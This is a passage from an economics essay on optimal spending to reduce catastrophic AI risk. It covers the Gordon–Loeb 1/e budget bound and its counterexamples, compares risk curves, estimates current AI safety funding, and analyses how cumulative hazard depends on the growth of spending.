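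With an S-shaped curve, the best time to spend depends on how much money the funder has. A rich funder spends quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while a poor one saves to reach it later. When AGI is likely by 2030, the best plan spends about 35% of the capital a year in the hard case and 25% in the easy case. When AGI is likely around 2040, it spends about 8% in the hard case and 18% in the easy case. A funder who can't leave the flat part of the curve should spend at a steadier rate.

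But a curve that is S-shaped in preparedness need not be S-shaped in spending. In Cook and Corlouer's model, research grows with spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces 23% more research that year. Their results also show diminishing returns to the size of the endowment. The discounted probability of success is 0.03 with almost no money, 0.09 with a tenth of the baseline endowment, 0.32 with the full endowment, and 0.67 with ten times the endowment. The first tenth of the baseline endowment therefore adds about 0.06, while each of the next nine adds about 0.025 on average.

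In the simplified version of the model, which has only one kind of spending, $t$ years of constant spending $x$ raise the logarithm of the odds of success by $l\,t\,x^{0.3}$. By our calculation, returns to $x$ increase over some range of spending only if the initial chance of success is below about 0.6%. It is well above that in all three standard cases. Cook and Corlouer do describe a case with an initial chance of 0.1%, where the best plan is to save for a late AGI even though an early one is more likely.

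Their funder also never faces the choice between a large program and none, because the model maximizes the probability of success and puts no value on leftover money. It can therefore be used to work out when to spend, but not whether safety is worth the cost. For the same reason, adding a fixed chance that AGI goes badly whatever the funder does leaves the best plan unchanged, whereas in Jones's model the budget falls when spending can't remove a larger share of the risk.

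The problem of multiple solutions does carry over. Any best plan must satisfy Cook and Corlouer's equations, but a worse plan can satisfy them too. Cook and Corlouer use additional optimization to avoid such plans and acknowledge that it doesn't always succeed. The model's inputs, of which there are around 40, are also uncertain. Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, sometimes no more. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) later used the model to value better forecasts and found a 40% gain for a funder who had been nearly certain of medium timelines and switched plans after learning that timelines were short.

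Philip Trammell, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, thought the approach roughly right for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget and whose choices don't affect what others do. A funder who controls only part of it has to anticipate how other funders and AI developers will respond, which requires game theory and quickly becomes intractable. Cook replied that treating the funders as one big actor was a reasonable approximation because they share a goal, and he doubted that their work changed the behavior of AI companies much.

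Trammell also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. One concerns the "fire alarm", an optional period shortly before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can still spend money. The relative value of spending before and after the alarm depends on the units of money, because the model raises the two amounts to different powers. For example, if research spending is $100 million in a year and the exponent is 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, the amounts measured in millions become 4.0 and 1.3, so early spending looks three times as productive. Measured in billions, they become 0.5 and 0.9, so late spending looks better.

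Cook answered that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, and that the order does not reverse when money is measured in millions, as it is in the model. But the sensitivity tests do include spending after the alarm, and their reported gains of 36% and 56% from a fire alarm depend on the choice of units. In later simulations that varied nearly all the inputs at random, Cook used the same exponents before and after the alarm. In those simulations, the best constant share of capital to spend was 4% to 6% a year.

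## An upper limit on the best budget, and the curves that break it

Companies face a small version of the planner's problem when they set a computer security budget. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. An attack succeeds with probability $v$ if the firm spends nothing extra. If $L$ is the cost of a breach times the probability of an attack, the expected loss without extra spending is $vL$. For two families of curves describing how spending lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, they found that the best budget is less than $1/e$, or about 37%, of this expected loss, however productive the spending is.

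In the running example, a 2% risk is an expected loss of 20, so the limit would be 7.4% of GDP a year. A planner could use this limit without knowing how effective safety spending is, the input with the least evidence behind it, but would still have to know that the curve is of the right kind.

### The two families

Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar lowers the risk, that each lowers it by less than the one before, and that enough money brings it as close to zero as the firm likes. Their two families are

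$$p(x) = \frac{v}{(\alpha x+1)^{\beta}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(x) = v^{\alpha x+1},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure the productivity of spending. The first is the shifted power law that also describes a planner who is unsure how effective safety work is. Its largest possible budget, as a share of the expected loss, is $(\beta/(\beta+1))^{\beta+1}$. This is 25% when $\beta$ is 1 and approaches $1/e$ as $\beta$ grows.

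The second family can be rewritten as an exponential, $v^{\alpha x+1} = v\,e^{-\alpha\ln(1/v)\,x}$. Its effectiveness is $\alpha\ln(1/v)$, which approaches zero as $v$ approaches 1. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $\alpha = 0.00001$ and $L$ = \$400,000, the firm should spend money only if $v$ lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range there is too little risk to remove, and above it protection costs too much. They mention a company trying to keep the planned sale of a division secret, where the news can leak from so many places that guarding it may not be worthwhile.

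Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objects that in this family, if an attack is initially certain to succeed, no amount of spending reduces that risk. Using this family for AI means assuming that safety spending is less productive when the initial risk is very high.

### Why the limit holds

The limit also applies to many curves outside these two families. A falling risk curve is log-convex if its logarithm is convex, meaning that each additional unit of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk as the previous unit, or a smaller one.

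Let $E$ be the expected loss with no spending, $x$ the best budget, and $y$ the expected loss that remains at that budget. At the best budget, one more unit of spending removes one unit of expected loss, which is a fraction $1/y$ of what remains. On a log-convex curve, all the earlier spending removed risk at least that fast in proportional terms. Spending $x$ has therefore divided the expected loss by at least $e^{x/y}$:

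$$E \ge y\,e^{x/y}.$$

On a graph of $\ln E$ against spending, this is the fact that a convex curve lies above its tangent. The tangent at the best budget has slope $-1/y$, so its height at zero spending is $\ln y + x/y$.

We don't know $y$, but we can ask which value makes the right side smallest for a given $x$. Its derivative with respect to $y$ is $e^{x/y}(1-x/y)$, which is negative when $y$ is below $x$ and positive when $y$ is above it. The minimum is at $y = x$, where the right side equals $e\,x$. Hence

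$$E \ge e\,x, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x \le \frac{E}{e}.$$

A big budget can be the best choice only when the initial expected loss was much bigger than the budget. If little loss remains after the spending, the program must have cut the initial loss by a large factor, so that loss was large, and if a lot remains, the initial loss was even larger than what remains. The exponential curve reaches the limit when spending equals the remaining loss, which happens at the peak of 7.4 found earlier, at an effectiveness of 0.136.

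*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives essentially this proof and extends it to curves with kinks. Baryshnikov independently reached the same result in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012). He derived it from Lyapunov's convexity theorem, a result about the totals one can reach by choosing among infinitely many tiny pieces, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's live blog of the conference where he presented it, *Workshop on the Economics of Information Security 2012* (2012).

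### Curves that qualify

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives a test for log-convexity, which requires the ratio $p\,p''/(p')^2$ to be at least 1. The ratio is exactly 1 for an exponential and $1 + 1/\beta$ for the shifted power law. A pure power of spending also passes, but its expected loss at zero spending is infinite, so the limit applies only to spending beyond the reference level.

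A sum of log-convex curves is also log-convex, because the parts that fall slowly make up more and more of what remains. The limit therefore holds under any uncertainty about the effectiveness of an exponential. It also holds with a floor, which is a part that doesn't fall at all, as Gordon and Loeb mention in a footnote. The limit can be tightened by applying it to the removable loss alone, because the floor doesn't affect the best budget. If the expected loss is 20 and half of it is removable, the best budget is at most 3.7.

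Products of log-convex curves also qualify. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) describes a model by Matsuura in which security spending lowers both the chance of an attack and the chance that the attack succeeds. Both chances fall exponentially, so their product does too, and the limit is still 37%.

Lelarge gives a reason to expect log-convexity in practice. A firm choosing from a list of independent protections buys those with the best value for money first. The resulting curve is log-convex if the firm can buy any fraction of a protection.

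### Curves that break the limit

On a logistic curve, every unit of spending removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the one before. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 3.3 and an expected loss of 5, the best budget was 4.3, more than the 1.8 the limit would allow. By our calculation, the best budget on that curve exceeds the limit when the initial risk is between about 0.5% and 1.3%. Below this range the best budget is zero, and above it 37% of the expected loss is enough to get past the threshold.

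Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who compared diminishing, S-shaped, constant and increasing returns in 2006. Hausken's logistic family is

$$p(x) = \frac{v}{1+\gamma\,(e^{\varphi x}-1)}.$$

It is the logistic curve used earlier, adjusted so that the risk at zero spending is exactly $v$. The best budget is zero for small risks and jumps to a positive level once the risk is large enough. Hausken found that with constant or increasing returns, the firm should spend either nothing or the maximum.

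Willemson thought these examples strayed too far from the original model, which assumes diminishing returns. But under Hausken's formula, the best budget can exceed the limit even when returns diminish from the start, as they do at $\gamma = 0.5$. By our calculation, the best budget in that case can reach 45% of the expected loss.

Willemson's own counterexample is a curve on which a budget of $b$ removes the danger completely:

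$$p(x) = v\left(1-\frac{x}{b}\right)^{k} \quad\text{for } x < b, \qquad p(x) = 0 \quad\text{for } x \ge b.$$

Here $k$ is an exponent, not the effectiveness. Returns diminish if $k$ is above 1, but each unit of spending removes a fraction $k/(b-x)$ of the remaining risk, and this fraction grows as spending $x$ approaches $b$, where the risk would reach zero. The best budget can be as large as $((k-1)/k)^{k-1}$ of the expected loss, which is 50% at $k = 2$ and approaches 100% as $k$ approaches 1. To meet Gordon and Loeb's requirement that the risk never reach zero, Willemson replaces the end of the curve with a long tail, which leaves the best budget unchanged. For $k$ between 1 and 2, he also has to drop their condition that the second derivative be continuous.

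Baryshnikov's counterexample was a slightly smoothed straight line. If every unit of spending removes 1.01 units of expected loss until none is left, the planner should remove all of it, which takes a budget equal to 99% of the original expected loss.

These are the highest best budgets that several curves allow, each at the effectiveness that makes the budget largest:

| Curve | Highest best budget as a share of expected loss | For an expected loss of 20 (% of GDP a year) |
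|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law, $\beta = 0.25$ | 13% | 2.7 |
| Exponential with a floor at half the risk | 18% | 3.7 |
| Shifted power law, $\beta = 1$ | 25% | 5.0 |
| Exponential | 37% | 7.4 |
| Hausken's logistic, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 45% | 9.0 |
| Willemson's curve, $k = 2$ | 50% | 10.0 |
| Willemson's curve, $k = 1.1$ | 79% | 15.7 |
| Single step at a known threshold | almost 100% | just under 20 |

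Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function is one of Willemson's curves. Their hazard rate is proportional to $(1-s)^{\beta}$, where $s$ is the safety share of GDP, so Willemson's $b$ is the whole of GDP and his $k$ is $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, a 10% risk and linear costs, the best budget is 50% of GDP, which is half of the expected loss. With $\beta = 100$, the best budget is at most 37.0% of the expected loss, because the function is then almost an exponential.

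### Costs that come in lumps

The limit also fails when a firm can't buy protection in small amounts. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security staff and equipment, so any extra spending buys some extra safety. A fixed cost adds to the total budget. In the running example, suppose a safety program needs a monitoring system that costs 3% of GDP a year before anything else works. With an effectiveness of 0.136, the best budget rises from 7.4% to 10.4% of GDP, which is 52% of the expected loss. The program is still worth having because spending and remaining loss total 17.7% of GDP, compared with 20% for doing nothing.

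Regulation can also make the returns to security spending rise in steps. Japan's economy ministry is preparing a system that grades companies' security with three, four or five stars. In Kanai and Matsuura's model of this system, the public rating deters attackers, and extra spending adds to that deterrence only when it earns another star. They argue that models with continuous returns don't explain such decisions well, because a firm in this system chooses among a few budgets. A star also attracts customers, so a firm may sensibly spend more than the avoided losses alone would justify. In their simulations, generous subsidies for the lowest grade can weaken a firm's incentive to move up to the next.

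There is little evidence for any particular curve, even in computer security, where breaches are common. A 2005 study by Tanaka and Matsuura, discussed in Willemson's later paper, used data on Japanese firms and email viruses and found that Gordon and Loeb's second family fitted better than the first. It tested only those two, so another family might have fitted better. At the conference where Baryshnikov spoke, Stefan Neuhaus argued that the usual smooth curves have little to do with reality. His data covered 379 vulnerabilities in three software projects. The rate of repairs peaked after a few years, then fell sharply in one project, fell unevenly in another and stayed high in the third. But the data track repairs over time, so we can't tell from them what an extra dollar would have achieved.

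### From a firm to a civilization

Gordon and Loeb deliberately exclude catastrophes by assuming a limit on the size of the loss. They write that the model isn't intended for national or public assets, because a decision-maker facing an immense loss would pay more than its expected value to avoid it. But the proof works for a loss of any size, as long as spending and loss are in the same units and the loss counts in proportion to its probability. The value of a statistical life roughly meets these conditions when the risk is small, but it is less suitable for a 20% or 50% chance of extinction.

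Assuming linear costs does little harm, because more realistic costs lower the limit. If the last unit of spending reduces utility $c$ times as much as the first, the same proof gives $x \le E/(ce)$. Under Jones's utility function, the limit falls from 7.4% to 6.4% of GDP for a 2% risk, and from 37% to 22% for a 10% risk. At a 10% risk, the best budget for Trammell and Aschenbrenner's function falls from 50% to 21%. That curve breaks the limit only because linear costs treat each unit of GDP given up as equally harmful, even when the total reaches half of GDP.

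The value of the loss matters far more. A firm can at least estimate lost sales and legal costs, although Gordon and Loeb admit that estimating a huge loss is difficult. If a catastrophe costs 10 years of GDP instead of the 100 in our example, which is close to what Chevalier's asteroid calculation would imply, the limit for a 2% risk is 0.7% of GDP a year. If it costs 1,000 years because future generations count, the limit is 74%. Two people who agree on the risk and the curve could therefore disagree about the limit by a factor of a hundred. Even the lowest figure is more than ten thousand times the \$50 million that Growiec and Prettner cite for AI safety spending in 2020, so the limit is no argument against raising spending from that level.

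The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model also pays for its own protection and bears its own losses. Countries share the danger of a global catastrophe, so each has reason to let others pay for safety. If a country with a quarter of the world's output pays for safety alone and counts only its own losses, the limit on its budget at a 2% risk is 1.8% of world output, compared with 7.4% for a planner who counts everyone's losses. Lelarge finds the same problem in computer networks, where each owner's spending also protects the others. In that model, security spending is always inefficient when owners decide for themselves. Spending less than 37% of the expected loss therefore doesn't show that the budget is right.

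## Different budgets from the same starting risk and elasticity

Suppose two advisers agree that society spends 0.1% of GDP a year on safety, that the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and that the local elasticity is 0.1. Both expect that raising spending by a tenth would lower the risk to about 1.98%. They disagree only about how risk responds to larger increases in spending. In the running example, where a catastrophe costs 100 years of GDP, one adviser's best budget can be twice the other's. The two best budgets can also be almost the same while the remaining risk differs by a factor of sixty.

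### Four curves through one point

At the reference spending, additional spending reduces risk at a rate of $0.1 \times 2\%/0.1$, or two percentage points per unit. An extra dollar at that level therefore reduces expected loss by \$20 under any of the curves. These conditions determine the constants in each formula.

In a power law, the elasticity is the exponent. In an exponential, the elasticity is the effectiveness times spending, so the effectiveness is 1. For the curve with a floor, we assume that half of the 2% is removable. That half has to respond twice as strongly to produce the same overall elasticity, so its effectiveness is 2.

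A logistic curve has three constants, so the risk and the elasticity leave one of them open. We set the width $s$ to 0.25. The elasticity of a logistic curve is $(x/s)(1-p/P)$, where $P$ is the ceiling, the highest risk the formula can give. With $x/s = 0.4$, an elasticity of 0.1 means that the current risk is three quarters of the ceiling. The ceiling is therefore 2.67% and the threshold is 0.375. (The risk at zero spending is 2.18%, because a curve with such a low threshold is already well below its ceiling there.)

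| Curve | Risk at spending $x$ | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains | Elasticity at the best budget | Budget plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | $0.02\,(0.1/x)^{0.1}$ | 1.52 | 1.52% | 0.10 | 16.8 |
| Exponential | $0.02\,e^{-(x-0.1)}$ | 3.10 | 0.10% | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Exponential, half removable | $0.01+0.01\,e^{-2(x-0.1)}$ | 1.60 | 1.05% | 0.15 | 12.1 |
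| Logistic | $0.0267/(1+e^{(x-0.375)/0.25})$ | 1.54 | 0.03% | 6.1 | 1.8 |

The budgets come from setting the marginal value of spending to 1. The exponential gives $20e^{-(x-0.1)} = 1$, so $x = 0.1+\ln 20$. With the floor, the exponent is twice as large and the planner stops at $x = 0.1+\tfrac12\ln 20$. The power law gives $1.59\,x^{-1.1} = 1$. For the logistic, the quadratic equation derived earlier has a root where 0.95% of the ceiling remains, which is a risk of 0.025% before rounding.

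Three of the four budgets are within 5% of one another, but about sixty times as much risk remains under the power law as under the logistic. Depending on the functional form, a government that spends 1.5% of GDP could remove almost all of the risk or still face three quarters of it.

This happens because, by the elasticity rule, the best budget equals the elasticity times the remaining expected loss, both measured at that budget. The elasticity is 0.1 and the loss is 15.2 under the power law, compared with 6.1 and 0.25 under the logistic, so both products are about 1.5. The elasticity at the best budget varies widely even within a single family of curves. In the twelve cases that Jones solves, all exponentials with a floor, it ranges from 0.058 to 0.70.

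The close agreement depends on the constants we chose. A logistic width of 0.1 gives a best budget of 0.86, and a width of 0.5 gives 2.28. As the width approaches 1, the ceiling rises and the threshold falls without limit, and the curve approaches the exponential, whose best budget is 3.10. For the curve with a floor, the best budget is $0.1 + \phi\ln 20$, where $\phi$ is the removable share of the risk at the reference spending. If only a fifth of the risk were removable, the best budget would be 0.70.

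Making half the risk irremovable lowers the best budget by about half here, compared with about a quarter earlier, when effectiveness was fixed at 1. The effect is larger because the removable part must fall twice as fast with spending to match the same observed elasticity, so further spending stops being worthwhile at a smaller budget.

The advisers would learn little about which curve is right from doubling the spending to 0.2% of GDP, where the risk is 1.87% under the power law, 1.81% under the exponential, 1.82% with the floor and 1.78% under the logistic. At 1% of GDP, the risk is 1.59% under the power law, 0.81% under the exponential, 1.17% with the floor and 0.20% under the logistic. These differences are large, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, and having survived so far is weak evidence for any one curve because survival is likely under all four.

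### Why lower reference spending reverses the order

If society instead starts out spending only 0.001% of GDP, a hundredth as much, with the same 2% risk and elasticity of 0.1, the best budget under the power law falls from 1.52% to 1.00% of GDP. Under the exponential it falls from 3.10% to 0.077%, so the exponential budget is now far below the power-law budget rather than above it.

| Reference spending (% of GDP a year) | Expected loss removed by one more dollar | Power law | Exponential | Exponential, half removable | Logistic |
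|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | \$2,000 | 1.00 | 0.077 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | \$200 | 1.24 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | \$20 | 1.52 | 3.10 | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| 1 | \$2 | 1.88 | 7.93 | 4.47 | 9.11 |

The last four columns give the best annual budget as a percentage of GDP. The width of the logistic is always 2.5 times the reference spending, because a fixed width of 0.25 would make an elasticity of 0.1 impossible in the top two rows.

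Lowering the reference spending while keeping the elasticity at 0.1 assumes that each dollar of safety work reduces risk more. If a 1% increase in one budget has the same effect on risk as a 1% increase in a budget a hundred times larger, each dollar in the smaller budget must achieve a hundred times as much. Under the exponential form, each further dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Cutting the risk to 37% of its starting level costs 1% of GDP a year when the reference spending is 0.1% of GDP, but only 0.01% when the reference is 0.001%. At the lower cost, the planner buys seven or eight such cuts, which brings the risk down to 0.001% for less than 0.1% of GDP a year.

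Under a power law, spending is highly productive only while it is low. Each doubling of the budget removes 6.7% of the remaining risk. Raising spending from 0.001 to 1 takes about ten doublings, which together halve the risk, and the last doubling costs as much as all the spending before it. Once spending reaches 1% of GDP, one more dollar removes about a dollar of expected loss, so the planner stops there, with a 1% risk remaining.

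In symbols, for a reference spending of $x_r$, the two budgets are

$$x_r\left(1+10\ln\frac{2}{x_r}\right) \quad\text{(exponential)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.88\,x_r^{1/11} \quad\text{(power law)}.$$

The exponential budget is nearly proportional to the reference spending, while the power-law budget barely depends on it. The two budgets are equal, at about 1.4% of GDP, when reference spending is about 0.033% of GDP.

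The result would be very different if the advisers had agreed on the value of an extra dollar instead of the elasticity. Suppose that an extra dollar removes \$20 of expected loss when society spends 0.001% of GDP, where the elasticity is only 0.001. The exponential budget is then 3.0% of GDP, about the same as before, but the power-law budget falls to 0.020%. Asking experts about percentages rather than dollars can therefore reverse which curve gives the larger budget, even if every expert answers consistently.

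### Where actual spending lies

With Gilson's figure for US GDP, the power-law and exponential budgets are equal when the reference spending is about \$10 billion a year. Known spending on AI safety is lower, although the total has grown quickly and nobody publishes a complete account.

Grants are the best-documented part of safety spending. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counted \$111.2 million for 2024. A New York Times column that DT Next reprinted as *Future-proofing* (2025) cites software engineer Stephen McAleese's estimate of a little over \$100 million worldwide that year.

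That figure is out of date. The amounts listed in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers, add up to about \$0.55 billion for 2025 and \$1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for \$400 million of the total in 2025 and \$1 billion in 2026. Some money may be counted twice because funders also give through each other, and several of the 2026 figures are extrapolations. For example, the \$350 million for Longview Philanthropy is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. The \$1.8 billion is about 0.006% of US GDP.

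AI companies also pay for safety work, which the digest leaves out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company calls the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least \$5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 6% would be about \$0.7 billion a year. This estimate is loose because it applies one week's share to half a year of spending, which may cover more than research. Anthropic also measured the share itself, though it says in *Measurements for understanding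 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures.

The only figures for other companies are staff counts. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Glass.ai that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI work full time on safety, 119 of them at Anthropic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that the estimates were too low. If spending on computing for safety were proportional to these staff numbers, it would total about \$2.2 billion a year across the four companies. Adding the grants would bring the total to \$4 billion, or 0.013% of US GDP. The share of world output would be about a quarter of that.

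These totals leave out salaries at the companies and most government programs, but the missing items would have to exceed everything counted here to bring spending above \$10 billion. The table's 0.01% row is therefore the closest to present conditions. In that row, the power law gives the largest budget at an elasticity of 0.1. A broader definition of safety spending that includes consumption given up because of regulation could move the reference past the point where the order changes.

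The budget depends as much on the elasticity as on current spending. At a reference spending of 0.01% of GDP, the power law and the exponential give the same budget, about 0.86% of GDP, if the elasticity is 0.055. If the elasticity is 0.01, which is Jones's guess, the exponential budget is 3.0% and the power-law budget is 0.19%. Current spending alone is therefore not enough to determine which curve gives the larger budget. Even the smallest of these budgets is about nineteen times the reference spending.

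An elasticity of 0.1 is also a strong claim at this level. If society spends \$4 billion a year, this elasticity implies that spending another \$400 million a year for ten years would lower the risk from 2% to 1.98%. For the United States alone, that reduction would be worth about \$60 billion a year over the same decade.

### Averaging the curves instead of the budgets

A planner who doesn't know which form is correct still has to choose one budget. The expected risk at each level of spending is the average of the risk curves, weighted by how likely each form is, so the planner should find the best budget for that average curve rather than average the best budgets for each form.

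Return to the reference spending of 0.1% and give equal weight to the power law, the exponential and the exponential with a floor. The marginal value of spending is now the average of three marginal values:

$$\tfrac13\left[1.59\,x^{-1.1}+20e^{-(x-0.1)}+20e^{-2(x-0.1)}\right]=1.$$

The solution is a budget of 2.33. The mean of the three separate budgets, 2.07, is too low. At 2.07, there is a one-in-three chance that the exponential curve applies, in which case the next dollar would remove \$2.80 of expected loss. Under the other two curves, the next dollar would remove less than \$1 of expected loss, so the planner would lose at most \$1 by spending it.

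The mean of the budgets can also be too high. At a reference spending of 0.01%, it is 0.68, while the averaged curve gives a budget of 0.58. The power law now gives the highest of the three budgets, but its curve is so flat that spending too little does limited harm. The mean therefore gives the power-law budget more weight than the loss from missing it justifies.

In both cases, using the mean costs little: about 0.04% of GDP a year at the higher reference spending and 0.02% at the lower one. The error can be more serious when the decision is whether to spend anything. Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP, which is a mean of best budgets, is an example. In his function, the share of the removable risk that survives is $(1-\xi)^{Tx}$, where $\xi$ is the share that a year's GDP would remove and $T$ is the number of years. He draws $\xi$ almost uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average of the curves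 is approximately

$$\int_0^1 (1-\xi)^{Tx}\,d\xi = \frac{1}{1+Tx}.$$

His uncertainty about effectiveness thus turns the exponential into a shifted power law, just as the gamma distribution did earlier. When we include all his other ranges, we calculate that the best single budget in his equation is 10.6% of GDP, well above 8.1%. But his equation counts only one year of costs. When we count the costs of every year, the first dollar spent reduces expected loss by only about half a dollar, and the best single budget is zero. The mean of the separate budgets would still be positive, because some of the draws combine a high risk with effective spending.

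### The cost of choosing the wrong curve

Suppose the planner assumes the power law and spends 1.52% of GDP, but the exponential is right. At that budget the risk is 0.48%, and spending plus remaining expected loss is 6.3% of GDP, compared with a minimum of 4.1%. The mistake costs 2.25% of GDP a year for ten years, or about \$700 billion a year for the United States. The reverse mistake, spending 3.10% when the power law is right, costs only 0.53% of GDP. The planner spends an extra 1.6% of GDP, but recovers two thirds of that because the risk falls from 1.52% to 1.42%.

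These are the costs for three budgets, in percent of GDP a year, at a reference spending of 0.1%:

| Budget | If the power law is right | If the exponential is right | If half the risk is removable | If the logistic is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 0 | 2.25 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 2.33 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3.10 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.31 |

The best budget is at least 1.52% of GDP on all four curves, so the advisers have no reason to argue about spending that much. They disagree about the next 1.6% of GDP, which is well worth spending under the exponential but costs more than it returns under the other curves. About a third of the money is lost under the power law, about two thirds if half the risk is removable, and more than four fifths under the logistic.

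A planner can avoid assigning probabilities to the curves by using minimax regret, which means choosing the budget with the smallest worst-case cost relative to the best choice in hindsight. For the three curves in the equal-weight average, that budget is 2.35, and its worst-case cost is 0.36% of GDP. The budget is close to the 2.33 from averaging, but the two rules need not agree in other cases.

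*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* applies minimax regret to a regulator who must fix the shares of computing power for safety, capability research and customers before learning how safety research works. Committing early to constant shares loses little across the technologies tested, as long as safety work doesn't also advance capability. If it does, customers may lose more or less from the same shares than the regulator expected. Learning about the technology would then change which allocations are feasible, as well as which one is best.

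## When cumulative hazard stays finite over time

The probability of survival is $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the cumulative hazard, so a civilization has some chance of lasting forever only if $H$ approaches a finite limit. A budget for a single decade doesn't determine whether it does, because $H$ also includes the hazard in later decades.

If the hazard rate is constant, cumulative hazard grows without limit. At 0.2% a year, it reaches 2 after a thousand years, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. After ten thousand years, the chance is about one in 500 million.

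A hazard that falls toward zero can still add up to infinity if it falls too slowly. Suppose it starts at 0.2% a year and then declines like $1/t$, so that it halves in the first century and reaches a tenth of its starting level after 900 years:

$$\delta(t) = 0.002\times\frac{100}{100+t}, \qquad H(T) = 0.2\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T}{100}\right).$$

The logarithm grows very slowly but without limit. The chance of survival is 62% after a thousand years, 40% after ten thousand and 16% after a million. If the hazard falls with the square of that fraction instead, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.2, and the chance of surviving forever is 82%. In general, if the hazard is proportional to $t^{-q}$, the cumulative hazard stays finite only if $q$ is above 1.

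### How fast spending has to grow

Under an exponential curve the hazard rate is $\delta_0e^{-kx}$, so constant spending leaves a constant hazard, and catastrophe is certain in the end. If spending grows like $c\ln t$, the hazard is

$$\delta_0\,e^{-kc\ln t} = \delta_0\,t^{-kc},$$

and its total is finite only if $kc$ exceeds 1. With an effectiveness of 1 per percent of GDP, spending then has to rise by more than 0.69% of GDP every time the elapsed time doubles. If spending grows linearly, as $ct$, the hazard falls exponentially and adds up to $\delta_0/(kc)$, which is finite for any positive $k$ and $c$.

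Under a power law, safety spending of $x$ gives a hazard of $\delta_0x^{-\beta}$, so if spending grows like $t^n$, the hazard is $\delta_0t^{-\beta n}$. Cumulative hazard then stays finite, leaving a positive chance of surviving forever, only if $\beta n$ exceeds 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, linear growth is too slow, and spending has to grow faster than $t^2$.

| Growth of safety spending | Total hazard, exponential curve | Total hazard, power law |
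|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Infinite |
| $c\ln t$ | Finite if $kc > 1$ | Infinite |
| $ct$ | Finite | Finite if $\beta > 1$ |
| $t^n$ | Finite | Finite if $\beta n > 1$ |
| $e^{nt}$ | Finite | Finite |

Under a power law, exponential growth in spending always keeps cumulative hazard finite, but the total can still be large. With $\beta = 0.01$ and spending that grows 2% a year, the hazard falls by only 0.02% a year. If it starts at 0.2% a year, cumulative hazard is 10, and the chance of surviving forever is one in 22,000.

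These conditions become stricter if technology makes the world more dangerous. If technology $A$ grows at rate $g$ and the hazard is proportional to $A^{\alpha}$, this growth multiplies the hazard by $e^{\alpha gt}$. Under the exponential curve, logarithmic growth in spending no longer keeps cumulative hazard finite, and linear growth does so only if $kc$ exceeds $\alpha g$. Under the power law, spending that grows as a power of time is never enough, and spending that grows at rate $n$ is enough only if $\beta n$ exceeds $\alpha g$. A society that spends a constant share of a growing economy on safety has $n = g$, so it needs $\beta > \alpha$. In his original paper, where consumption is the source of danger, Aschenbrenner warned that eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises strongly with the scale of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

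### Dollars or a share of GDP

Safety spending in dollars can grow for as long as the economy does, but its share of GDP can't exceed 100%. Suppose a society spends 3% of GDP on safety forever while its economy grows 2% a year. If the hazard depends on dollars spent and $\beta$ is 0.5, an annual hazard that starts at 0.2% falls by 1% a year, and the society has an 82% chance of lasting forever. If the hazard depends only on the share of GDP, it stays at 0.2% and catastrophe is eventually certain.

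Which of these is more accurate depends on the danger. A telescope that searches for asteroids works equally well in a large or small economy, but if every laboratory needs its own safety equipment, a country with twice as many laboratories has to buy twice as much.

The 100% cap on the safety share matters most when hazard falls exponentially with that share and technology keeps raising the danger. With $\alpha = 1$, growth of 2% and an effectiveness of 1 per percent of GDP, the share has to rise by 0.02 percentage points a year to hold the hazard steady, and would reach 100% after 5,000 years. At the effectiveness in Jones's baseline, 0.069, it has to rise by 0.29 points a year and reaches 100% in about 350 years.

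Trammell and Aschenbrenner's functions also depend on the share, but they don't have this limit. Their main hazard function approaches zero as society consumes an ever smaller share of its output, and the ratio of safety goods to consumption in their redundancy model has no upper bound. In both cases, consumption can still grow, because output can grow faster than the consumed share shrinks.

Growiec and Prettner describe the switch from safety goods to a share of output in a footnote. However, they write the danger as a power of consumption, while the 2024 paper uses a power of technology. Consumption is technology times the share consumed, so their version belongs to the same family, with a larger exponent on that share.

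### The risk Kuznets curve

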